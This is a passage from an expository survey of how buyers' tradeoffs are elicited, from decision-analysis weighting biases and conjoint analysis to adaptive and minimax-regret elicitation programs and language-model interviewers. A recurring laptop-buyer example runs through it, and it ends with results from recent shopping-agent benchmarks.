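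Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights. He would have buyers name a terrible price and an excellent one from their own experience, score every option on that fixed scale, and use ordinary importance weights. He tested this on 42 staff and graduate students with three cars priced within $200 of each other. The most expensive car was clearly better on everything else. His method ranked it first for all 42 participants, and swing weights ranked it first for 41. Six people's swing weights ranked the cheapest car above the middle one, which Monat counts as an error. But the cheapest car cost $100 less and was only one mile per gallon and one style point worse, so a careful buyer could prefer it. Two thirds of the participants found importance weights easier to use. The experiment is better evidence that people find swing weighting awkward than that it leads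 them to the wrong car.

### Splitting an attribute

Splitting an objective into more attributes can also change the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more total weight when it was split into more attributes. This happened with several weighting methods, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

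Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose the translator moves only 60% of the way from equal weights to his considered ones. The table shows what happens if the analyst then splits "battery life" into battery life when writing and battery life on video calls, which matter equally to the translator.

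| | Considered weight | Stated weight, three attributes | Stated weight, battery life split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Battery life (total) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Mass | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Implied value of an hour | $48 | $58 | $76 |

The split adds $18 to the implied price of an hour, though he has learned nothing new about batteries. If Jacobi and Hobbs are right, an analyst can use their model to estimate how far people move from equal weights and correct for it.

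Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against inferring too much about individuals from these experiments, because most of the evidence is averages over large groups. If one person gives price a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the average is 0.5, which looks like a tendency toward equal weights even though neither person showed one. The bias in the group average may therefore be a poor guide to how much to correct any one buyer's weights.

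### Objectives that people leave out

Even perfect weights cover only the attributes on the list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how complete such lists are. They asked MBA students to write down every objective relevant to choosing a business school, and then to tick the relevant ones on a master list of 28. The 62 students who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 on average. When they matched these against their own lists, they found they had written down only 6.0 of them. The missed objectives included four of the average student's ten most important.

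Students might have overrated the objectives they remembered writing, so in a second study 70 executive MBA students picked their top ten and ranked them about a week later. Thirty-five percent of these students had not written down the objective they ranked first.

More time didn't solve the problem. In a third study, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through. On average, they came up with only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they gave an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had thought of and 6.8 to those they had missed. To check whether students would rate anything highly, the researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it averaged 2.9.

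Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software in the 1990s, when he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, but the average executive mentioned only 14, and just one mentioned more than half. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, because the executives endorsed the full list as a group and nobody recorded which objectives each of them personally accepted.

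The student figures also call for some caution. Ticking an objective takes less effort than thinking of one, and some items overlap, such as "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". But Bond and colleagues let students match one written objective to several on the master list, and thought that many had matched too generously, which would make their lists look more complete than they were. The researchers did not test whether a longer list leads to a better decision, but it plausibly could. If the translator types all day and forgets to mention the keyboard, he could buy B for good reasons and dislike it within a week.

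Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, take these results as support for analysts' common practice of prompting people with a generic checklist. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tried several kinds of help. Giving people the names of categories increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality, and so did challenging people to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing.

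### Whether there is a tradeoff to find

Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), and Payne, Bettman and Schkade, in *Measuring Constructed Preference* (1999), argued that people often have no value for something like an hour of battery life until somebody asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, these results may not be measurement error, because the translator may have had no true value to measure.

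The case for this view is strong. Choice and matching give answers that differ in a consistent direction, so the analyst can't average the errors away by repeating one method, as she could if they were random. She would only get a more precise version of that method's answer. She can't confidently average across methods either, because she has nothing to compare them with except more answers. Checking for consistency doesn't settle the matter, because asking the translator whether he would really pay $48 gives him a number to start from. He may agree to $48, but he might have agreed just as readily to $40.

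Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment in which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a job with little social contact and a 20-minute commute, and a more sociable job with a 60-minute commute. When people imagined leaving an isolated job only 10 minutes from home, 70% chose the shorter commute. When they imagined leaving a very sociable job 80 minutes away, only 33% did. The two jobs on offer were the same in both versions. People seem to have judged each job by what they would lose compared with the old one, and to have disliked losses more than they liked similar gains. Similarly, a laptop buyer's choice could depend on whether the old machine was light or had a long battery life.

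The same review mentions studies in which people offered similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl. It is hard to derive a sensible value per bird from those answers. But these results don't show that people's tradeoffs are arbitrary. Someone who uses a laptop on trains will probably value battery life more than someone who uses one at a desk, however the analyst asks. Buyers also know more about laptops than most people know about wildfowl, so they have more to base their answers on.

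Decision analysts mostly reply that if people construct preferences, they can do it well or badly. Payne, Bettman and Schkade argued this themselves and proposed a "building code" in their subtitle. Keeney described 12 common mistakes in making value tradeoffs and how to avoid them. The mistakes include ignoring the range of consequences and failing to check answers against each other. Weber and Borcherding (1993), in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, surveyed the experiments and, according to Monat, advised against any method that relies on judgments of importance.

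Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, suggest remedies for each problem. For insensitivity to ranges, they recommend stating the ranges, using swing weights or explicit tradeoffs, and checking one method against another. For splitting, they suggest weighting groups of attributes before the attributes within each group, and asking for ratios instead of having people distribute points. For missing objectives, they suggest prompts and group sessions. They also class all three problems, along with anchoring on an initial number, as difficult to correct, so good interviewing reduces these errors but may not remove them.

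The reply works better for some findings than for others. If the analyst shows the translator that his hour of battery life lost $9.60 in value because she redrew the price scale, he will presumably agree that this was an accident and fix it. The same goes for a forgotten keyboard. But if he values six hours at $288 when matching and won't pay $250 for them when choosing, he may compare both answers and still not know which to give up. Morton and Fasolo note that people can find such discoveries distressing and may reject the analysis. The analyst could then report a range, say $40 to $48 an hour, and check whether the choice of laptop changes within it. Here it doesn't, because if his value for lower mass stays the same, B beats A whenever an hour is worth more than about $37.

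### Whether precise weights are necessary

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974 that the main thing is to pick the right variables and add them up, which would avoid the difficulty of obtaining weights. Dawes developed the case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One of his examples used test scores, college grades and the quality of the applicant's college to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the professors' later ratings. Adding up the three variables with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. Weights that a regression had estimated from other students gave only 0.38, because estimates from small samples contain errors.

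Dawes was predicting an outcome he could check, and his variables tended to rise together, since students with good grades often have good test scores. Under those conditions, very different weights produce similar rankings. Weights matter more for laptops on a shortlist, because none of them dominates another. A is the cheapest and the heaviest, while C is the lightest and the most expensive, so their ranking depends heavily on the weights given to price and mass.

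Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron offered a compromise in *SMARTS and SMARTER* (1994). The buyer only has to rank the worst-to-best improvements. With three attributes, the ranking allows any weights that satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and add up to 1. Every such set is a mixture of three extreme cases: all the weight on the top attribute, half on each of the top two, or a third on each. If we have no reason to favor any of the allowed weights, we can use their average, which is also the average of the three extremes:

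w₁ = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18

w₂ = (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 5/18

w₃ = (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 2/18.

Edwards and Barron expected these rank-order weights to do about 98% as well as swing weights. The table shows them, and several alternatives, applied to the translator's original scales.

| Weights on price, battery life and mass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
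| Rank-order: 11/18, 5/18, 2/18 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Half on price, half on battery life | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| All on price | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

For the translator, equal weights favor B, as do his own weights, while rank-order weights favor A, which is worth $64 less to him. Equal weights give the right answer largely by luck, because they imply that an hour of battery life is worth $80, well above his $48, and this error happens to favor B. They also favor B for the surveyor, who cares most about mass and would pay $340 to have C instead. Rank-order weights correctly favor C for her. Two people prove little, but the pattern makes sense. Equal weights don't depend on what a buyer wants, so they do most harm to someone whose priorities are unusual.

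Neither shortcut avoids the earlier problems. Equal weights depend on the ranges as much as any other weights do, and so does a ranking. If all the laptops cost between $900 and $1,200, the translator should rank price last, since saving $300 is worth less to him than ten more hours of battery life or 1.2 kg less mass. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that rank-order weights can also introduce biases. If the analyst splits battery life into two equal halves, each half matters less to the translator than mass, so mass moves up to second place. The formula for four attributes then cuts the total weight on battery life from 0.28 to 0.21 and raises the weight on mass from 0.11 to 0.27.

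Rough weights are enough when every set of weights the buyer might reasonably hold picks the same option, or when the options are so close in value that a wrong choice would matter little. The first condition is easy to check. Any set of weights that fits the ranking is a mixture of the three extreme cases, and an option's total under those weights is the same mixture of its totals in the extreme cases. An option that wins in all three therefore wins for every set of weights that fits the ranking. B beats C in the last three rows of the table, so the translator can drop C after only ranking three improvements. A beats B in only one of those rows, so the ranking isn't enough to choose between them. To choose, he has to judge whether six more hours of battery life and 0.36 kg less to carry are together worth $320.

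## Software that asks the questions, 1978 to 2026

A program can show the translator whole laptops and work out from his reactions what an hour of battery life is worth to him. Market researchers call this conjoint analysis, a name Paul Green and V. Srinivasan proposed in a 1978 review. The method grew out of Luce and Tukey's conjoint measurement, after psychometricians developed ways to turn a person's ranking of product descriptions into a score for each attribute level. It became the most common way for companies to study consumers' tradeoffs, and European research firms reported about 1,000 commercial conjoint projects over one five-year period.

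### Weights from ratings and choices

In the simplest version, buyers rate whole products. Suppose the translator rates four laptops of the same mass out of 100.

| | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | 71 | 81 |
| $1,300 | 44 | 58 |

The two cheaper laptops average 76 points and the two more expensive ones average 51, so saving $400 is worth 25 points. The 12-hour laptops average 69.5 and the 8-hour ones 57.5, so four more hours are worth 12 points. That is 3 points an hour and 0.0625 points a dollar, which makes an hour worth 3 / 0.0625 = $48. Four more hours added 10 points at the lower price and 14 at the higher one. Using the averages means treating this difference as noise, though he might value battery life more on an expensive machine. With more attributes and laptops, a regression can estimate these tradeoffs in the same way.

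Buyers can also choose between products, which is closer to what they do in a shop. The usual way to analyze choices is the logit model, which gives each option a score u and assumes that buyers usually, but not always, take the option with the higher score. The probability of choosing B over A is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(A) − u(B))).

The score is a sum, with one coefficient for each attribute, and the analyst looks for the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose buyers like the translator make 1,000 choices between laptops that differ only by $100 in price, and take the cheaper one 731 times. The difference in score that produces these odds is ln(731/269) = 1.00, so the price coefficient is −0.01 per dollar. In another 1,000 choices, between laptops that differ only by two hours of battery life, they take the longer-running one 723 times. Since ln(723/277) =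 0.96, the battery coefficient is 0.48 per hour. Willingness to pay for an hour is the battery coefficient divided by the size of the price coefficient:

0.48 / 0.01 = $48.

If the buyers had been more careless, both coefficients would have been closer to zero, but their ratio would still be $48 as long as both shrank by the same proportion.

The model also predicts how often people will buy each laptop. B is worth $64 more than A to the translator, which is 0.64 on this scale, so he would choose B over A about 65% of the time. If C is on the shelf too, the predicted shares are 33% for A, 63% for B and 4% for C. If the shop again sells B under a second brand name, the model gives the two copies of B 77% between them and wrongly cuts A's share to 20%, because it treats the copy as a new option that takes buyers from all the others in proportion to their shares.

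Conjoint analysis doesn't require people to state importance weights, which they adjust too little when an attribute's range changes. Its coefficients are already expressed per dollar and per hour. But they are estimated from choices, so the prominence effect may exaggerate the influence of price.

Companies often want to know about a market rather than one person. If half the buyers are like the translator and half are like the surveyor, whose weights make an hour worth $120, a single set of coefficients will imply a value that suits neither. A program that advises one buyer needs that buyer's own answers, but few people will make hundreds of comparisons to choose a laptop.

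### Choosing the next question

A program needs fewer answers if it asks only questions that could change its recommendation. Chajewska, Koller and Parr proposed a way to do this in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). The program starts with a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions, perhaps based on earlier interviews with similar people. It finds the option with the highest expected utility and estimates how much the user would lose, on average, by choosing it. If the expected loss is small enough, the program stops. Otherwise it asks the question whose answer should improve the final choice most, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and repeats the process.

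Suppose a new customer has either the translator's weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) or the surveyor's (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with equal probability. The expected scores are the same as the couple's equal averages: 0.445 for A, 0.590 for B and 0.548 for C, so the program would recommend B. A customer with the surveyor's weights would lose 0.085 by buying B instead of C, so the expected loss is half that, about 0.043.

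The program could ask the customer to choose between B and C. People sometimes answer out of line with their weights, so suppose someone with the surveyor's weights would choose C 70% of the time, and someone with the translator's would do so 15% of the time. If the customer chooses C, the probability of the surveyor's weights becomes

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.35 / 0.425 ≈ 0.82.

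C's expected score rises to 0.82 × 0.675 + 0.18 × 0.42 ≈ 0.63. B scores 0.59 under both sets of weights, so the program switches to C. If the customer chooses B, the probability of the surveyor's weights falls to 0.26 and the program keeps recommending B. The question has a 42.5% chance of raising the recommended option's expected score by about 0.04, so asking it adds about 0.017 on average.

Asking the customer to choose between A and B would be worth nothing, because the program would learn something about the customer but recommend B either way. Suppose someone with the surveyor's weights would choose B 92% of the time, and someone with the translator's would choose it 60% of the time. If the customer chose B, the probability of the surveyor's weights would rise to 0.61, but C's expected score would be only 0.57, still below B's. If the customer chose A, C's expected score would fall,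 and A would still score less than B.

This calculation averages over two people the customer might be, so it needs the same comparison between people's scales as the couple's joint decision. If the program counted losses in dollars, it would start by recommending C. (Researchers have since trained language models to imitate this kind of updating.)

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on a harder decision, whether a pregnant woman should have a test for Down's syndrome and which one. The tests raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how she feels about each of the model's 108 possible outcomes. Each question asked whether she would prefer one outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and worst ones. With a looser stopping rule, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age. With a stricter one, it needed 5.9 to 9.0,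 and the average loss was at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions were fairly easy because they were usually far from the point where she would find the two options equally good.

Instead of questioning women live, the researchers used utility functions collected from 51 women in an earlier study. They built the starting distribution from four fifths of these functions and took the answers from the rest. The program treated every answer as exactly right. The results show that a few accurate answers can be enough for a good decision. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which examines when another question is worth the user's effort, takes the same view. The results don't show how well the method works when people change their minds.

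### Minimizing the worst regret

A program can also do without probabilities. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, keep track only of which utility functions are still possible. An option's regret under one of these functions is the gap between its score and the best option's score. Its maximum regret is the largest gap under any function that is still possible:

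MR(x) = max over v of [max over x′ of v(x′) − v(x)],

where v is a possible value function and x′ is any available option. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the only information available is that the translator ranks the price improvement first, battery life second and mass third. Because the scores are weighted sums, each option's regret is largest at one of the three extreme sets of weights that fit this ranking.

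| Regret if the weight is | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on price | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Half on price, half on battery life | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Equal on all three | 0.17 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The program recommends A. It then asks the translator to choose between two imaginary options. The first is a guaranteed laptop with the best price but the worst battery life and mass. The second is a gamble with a 60% chance of a laptop that is best on everything and a 40% chance of one that is worst on everything. He takes the gamble, so his price weight must be below 0.6, which rules out the possibility that he cares only about price. B's maximum regret falls to 0.06 while A's stays at 0.17, so the program now recommends B, which is the right laptop for him.

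Boutilier and colleagues prefer this to the Bayesian method for two main reasons. First, good starting distributions are hard to obtain for a wide range of users, while upper and lower bounds are easier to get. Second, a recommendation that is good on average may be very bad for the person who receives it. They report that procurement clients wanted a guarantee that they weren't missing large savings, even if the chance of missing them was low.

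Boutilier and colleagues also acknowledge the standard objections that minimax regret can be too cautious and that adding an option can change which of the existing ones it recommends. In the table, this caution led the program to reject B at first because of a hypothetical buyer who would give up any amount of battery life to save a dollar. They reply that a few questions usually rule out such extreme cases, as the gamble did here.

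Their simplest strategy for choosing questions is to find the score with the widest range of possible values and ask whether it lies in the upper or lower half. This strategy has only a weak guarantee. A program that had to find thirty scores, one for each of ten levels each of price, battery life and mass, might need 150 questions to bring the maximum regret below 0.1 if each score could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Asking only about the current recommendation and the rival that would cause the most regret worked better in their experiments. The calculations are feasible for large catalogs. In a car-rental problem with 62 billion possible configurations, one run took about 25 seconds to find the recommendation with the smallest maximum regret.

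The guarantee holds only if the answers are right, and Boutilier and colleagues set aside inconsistent answers and the effects of wording. If the translator misjudges the gamble and takes the certain laptop, the program rules out any price weight below 0.6. A then scores at least as well as B and C under every remaining set of weights, so the program would recommend A with a maximum regret of zero and need no more answers. A Bayesian program that allows for mistakes would have lowered the probability of his true weights without ruling them out, and later answers could have corrected the error.

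### Shoppers with decision aids

In *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, Häubl and Trifts (2000) ran a controlled experiment in a simulated online store to test whether two software aids helped shoppers choose better. A recommendation agent asked shoppers for importance weights and minimum acceptable levels, then gave them a personalized list of products. A comparison matrix put the products they were considering side by side and sorted them by any attribute. Shoppers who had the recommendation agent searched less, seriously considered fewer but better products, and made better purchases. The matrix also led shoppers to consider fewer and better products, but it improved only some measures of purchase quality.

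The recommendation agent helped even though it asked about importance directly, perhaps because rough weights are enough to remove the worst products from a long list.

Later experiments suggest more modest benefits. Poirier (2025), in *Two Essays on the Consumer's Decision-Making Assisted by Recommendation Agents*, combined 472 results from 125 studies published between 1999 and 2025. On average, recommendation agents improved decision quality by 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.30. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen shopper with an agent would do better than one without it about 55% of the time. The studies compared using an agent with shopping alone or with human help, and the benefit was much smaller when that help came from an expert.

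Shoppers felt that the agents saved them effort, but measures such as time spent showed no clear saving. Agents that asked for preferences directly didn't improve decisions significantly more than agents that relied on other information, such as past purchases. This is some evidence against the idea that more questions lead to better purchases. However, Poirier compared very different agents and products, and probably few of the agents chose their questions as carefully as the methods above.

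### Learning what tenants want

Choosing a home is a harder test because people do it rarely and care about many things at once. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) built a system that learns from choices between pairs of homes. They tested it on 94,815 listings in Madrid, each described by 12 features such as price, floor area and distance to the metro.

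The system works in several steps:

1. A language model interviews the user, sets limits such as a maximum price, and ranks the 12 features by importance.
2. The program draws random weights, with larger ones likely for features near the top of the ranking, and uses them to answer five comparisons on the user's behalf. This gives it a starting point.
3. A neural network compresses the 12 features into six numbers, so that the program has less to learn.
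4. The program asks the user to compare 25 pairs of homes and updates its estimate after each answer. It picks pairs in which the better home is likely to be very good.

The program doesn't assume that a home's value is the sum of its separate scores, so in principle it could learn that a tenant cares about the metro only when the home is far from the center.

Simulated users answered the questions. For the main result, a language model played four characters, including a student and a parent of two young children. The interviewing model read a description of each character instead of talking to them. After the 25 comparisons, the system ordered 61.3% of pairs of test homes correctly. The same kind of program without the compression or the interview got 53.9%, and guessing would get about 50%.

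This is a real improvement, but the system still got almost two pairs in five wrong. Most of the gain came from the compression. With no interview and fixed starting weights that the researchers wrote by hand, the compressed version reached 60.5%, which is too close to 61.3% to distinguish the two. One possible reason is that the published formula centers every random weight on zero, so a high rank for price makes price matter more without specifying that the tenant wants it to be low.

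When the language model set the starting weights directly instead of ranking the features, accuracy fell to 48.8%, no better than guessing. With a different language model, accuracy was 55.8%, close to that of the other versions, so this failure may not occur with every model. Eichelbeck and colleagues say their characters may not reflect how people decide, and list tests with human users as future work.

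### What someone has to specify first

The prenatal program needed between two and nine questions on average, while the housing program still made many mistakes after 25. This is partly because the prenatal program only had to find a good course of action, while the housing program was tested on ranking randomly chosen homes, most of which a tenant would never consider. The prenatal program also started with much more information, including a distribution from women facing the same decision and a complete list of the possible outcomes.

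Every method here reduces the number of questions by fixing something in advance. The logit model needs a formula for the score. Bayesian methods need a starting distribution and a rule for how often people answer wrongly. Minimax regret needs initial bounds, and Boutilier and colleagues' version also needs someone to specify which attributes interact, so a program for the commuter would have to treat battery life and mass as a group from the start. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, 2026) describes a procedure that can recover two people's separate value functions without a record of who gave which answer. It would suit a couple sharing one account, but it assumes that each person's overall score is the sum of their component scores, that neither person makes mistakes, and that the points where each component scale changes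 slope are given in advance.

A wrong starting distribution matters less as the user answers more questions, as long as it doesn't rule out their real preferences. But those answers can't correct an attribute list that leaves out something the user cares about. Eichelbeck and colleagues chose their 12 features by hand, and a tenant who cares about daylight or a quiet neighbor can't express this by comparing price, floor area and distance to the metro. Asking each user for a list wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because people forget objectives that matter to them.

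A missing attribute can also distort a program's estimate of how much the others matter. Suppose the lighter laptops in a shop tend to have worse keyboards, and the translator, who types all day, keeps choosing the heavier ones. A program that has only price, battery life and mass will infer that he doesn't mind carrying a heavier laptop, and may then recommend a heavy one with a bad keyboard.

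## Language models as interviewers, 2023 to 2026

The simplest way to find out about the keyboard is to ask the translator what he does with his laptop all day. Earlier programs couldn't do this because they could only use ratings, rankings, choices or numbers as answers. A language model can ask an open question, infer from the reply that he types for a living, and suggest the keyboard as a fourth attribute. If he has never thought about keyboards, it can explain that the keys on thin laptops often move less when pressed, which some people find uncomfortable. His answer that he types all day doesn't specify a tradeoff, so the model still has to find out how many dollars or hours of battery life he would give up for a better keyboard.

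### Five-minute interviews

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could learn more by interviewing people than they would tell it unprompted. The 388 participants each had about five minutes. Some described their preferences in writing or labeled examples, while others answered questions that GPT-4 wrote during the session. GPT-4 then predicted how participants would judge new cases: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid.

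In the published version, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report that open questions, such as one about hobbies, led to better predictions than written descriptions for articles and email addresses. For stealing bread, the two methods did about equally well. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and said the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. The researchers first let people chat freely with the model, but it sometimes repeated itself or lost track of the task, so they restricted it to one type of question at a time.

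These interviews didn't ask how much of one thing people would give up to get more of another. That matters little for choosing articles, because someone can read about both tennis and space, but a list of likes isn't enough to choose a laptop.

A language model may also change the preferences it asks about. Li and colleagues saw no sign of this, since people who had talked to GPT-4 judged the test cases much as other participants did. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found a temporary shift toward personal concerns after people had talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, although the models left the choice to the person. The decisions in that study set personal advancement against commitments to someone close. The two studies' results may differ because these models presented considerations on both sides, while GPT-4 mostly asked questions. A model that brings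 up an attribute, such as keyboards, is also presenting a consideration. If people construct their preferences as they answer, some influence is probably unavoidable.

### Training models to ask

GPT-4 had only general instructions to ask informative questions. Montazeralghaem, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model specifically for the job. (One of them was Craig Boutilier, who had earlier worked on minimax regret.) They borrowed an idea from image generators that learn to restore pictures from noise:

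1. Start with a written profile of someone's taste in films, which might include action films, Steven Spielberg and a limited interest in animated musicals.
2. Have a large model sort these items from general to specific and write a question that would reveal each one.
3. Delete the items one at a time, the most specific first, until nothing is left.
4. Train a smaller model to reverse the process, by asking the question that would restore the next missing item.

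The trained model asked about genres before directors and recovered more of a simulated viewer's profile. This order makes for a natural conversation, but Chajewska and colleagues' program would have started with whichever question was most likely to improve the final decision. For example, screen size is a fairly general feature of laptops, but asking about it is useless if every laptop on the shortlist has the same screen. A model could also recover the whole profile without learning any tradeoffs, because the profile only lists what the person likes.

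This training assumes that people know the answers to the model's questions. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model with a simulated user who has to discover what they want. For example, the user might start out wanting a poem about an animal, and can't ask for a cat until the model has brought up pets. The model earns a point for each more specific wish the user discovers, and loses up to a point for a reply that is too long.

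Simply telling a model to help users discover what they want had mixed results. One model's score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0% because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer yet. Another model showed users concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. In a study with 75 people, those who used a specially trained model for writing tasks were more satisfied and finished sooner.

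### Buyers who can't answer yet

Shoppers may also be unable to answer a question until they have seen or learned something. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use a distinction from economics between three types of product feature, each of which calls for a different action from the agent.

| Type of feature | Possible laptop example | What lets the buyer form a preference |
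|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question |
| Experience | How glossy the screen is | Examples of real products |
| Credence | Whether the memory is replaceable | A technical explanation |

Examples and explanations also work for search features, but questions work only for search features. The same feature can be a different type for different people. For example, a repair technician could say right away whether she wants replaceable memory.

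To test whether questions alone are enough to learn people's preferences, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. All asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. For every feature except gender, participants differed in which of the three options they chose. These results support the idea that questions alone aren't enough, although the researchers counted any written preference as a success. They didn't check whether participants would still hold that preference a week later or would choose a sweater that matched it.

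Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test with 300 simulated buyers of clothes, films and books. Each buyer has one target item, the last thing a real customer bought or rated highly. At first, buyers know only a few of their own preferences. A clothes buyer starts with about 4 of 37 on average. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask questions, show products and explain features. It then searches the catalog and recommends five items, and the buyer picks one using only the preferences formed so far. The agent succeeds if the buyer picks the target.

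When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the full list of preferences at the start, it found the target 94.3% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of product. When it had to learn them through conversation, the buyer ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. The highest score by any of the five models on any kind of product was 56%, by GPT-5.2 for clothes, but GPT-5.2 averaged 27.7% overall. In an easier version, where a question could reveal any preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0%, so its success rate fell by about half when some preferences required examples or explanations.

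The transcripts suggest several reasons. No model volunteered technical explanations, so buyers never formed preferences about credence features. The models showed products but often described only the features the buyer had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones, its average score rose from 36% to 46%. GPT-5.2 also tended to stop too soon, ending 37% of its conversations after two turns. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, typically used all five turns and had the highest average score. Companies have released much stronger models since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date. But a stronger model won't necessarily explain more unless its developers train or instruct it to.

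### What simulated buyers leave out

CoShop's buyers don't make tradeoffs. Each buyer prefers the target item's level of every feature, and any other item counts as a failure. If the translator were a CoShop buyer with laptop B as his target, buying A and buying C would count as equally bad, even though he would lose only $64 in value with A and $272 with C. An agent could do well on this test without learning what an hour of battery life is worth to anyone.

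CoShop uses purchase histories to estimate which features each buyer understands, and treats values that are rare in the catalog as requiring an explanation. Oddly, this rule means that all 100 book buyers need a technical explanation before they can have a preference about the author. This probably makes the test harder than real shopping. But one example or explanation is always enough, and the buyers never change their minds, which makes it easier.

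*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) scores each conversation based on the utility of the final choice, not on whether it matches a single right answer. Each simulated decision maker has a hidden table that gives a utility for every possible solution, so an agent that finds a close second-best gets most of the credit. This is closer to multi-attribute utility theory, but a language model with a table of exact utilities still differs from a person who has never worked out what they want.

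Comparisons with real people give further reason for caution about simulated users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people and simulated customers bring the same retail problems, such as returning an order, to the same agent. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. These figures are rough because there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated ones were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. An interviewer that has practiced only on such users may be unprepared for buyers who lose interest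 after a few questions.

Conversation also works better for some people than for others. The agent in Seshadri and colleagues' study completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap would presumably be smaller for a program that only asks people to pick between two laptops.

### Preferences that bend or appear late

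*ACCORD* (August 2026) tests shopping and travel-planning agents with buyers who may be willing to compromise, want something that doesn't exist, or notice halfway through that another feature matters. One simulated shopper wants dairy-free protein powder for at most $45. They would prefer it to be free of genetically modified ingredients, but a product that isn't still gets 4 out of 10 points for that preference. They ask for strawberry and will accept vanilla if strawberry isn't available. They also want a package with 19 servings, but will say so only if the agent mentions that size.

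The strongest model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had these average scores with the standard instructions, where 1 means that it fully satisfied every preference of that type:

| Type of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: the buyer insists on it but reveals it only when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft: the buyer would accept less | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable: the buyer has to settle for an alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
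| Triggered: the buyer forms it only after the agent mentions the feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Soft preferences scored high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it ignores them. Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in shopping, though the 100 scenarios contained only about 35 of them. In travel planning, where triggered preferences were more common, unachievable preferences were slightly harder. Claude satisfied all of a shopper's preferences in about 26% of cases. Asking it to state before each step whether it was unsure about the shopper's wishes raised this only to 29%.

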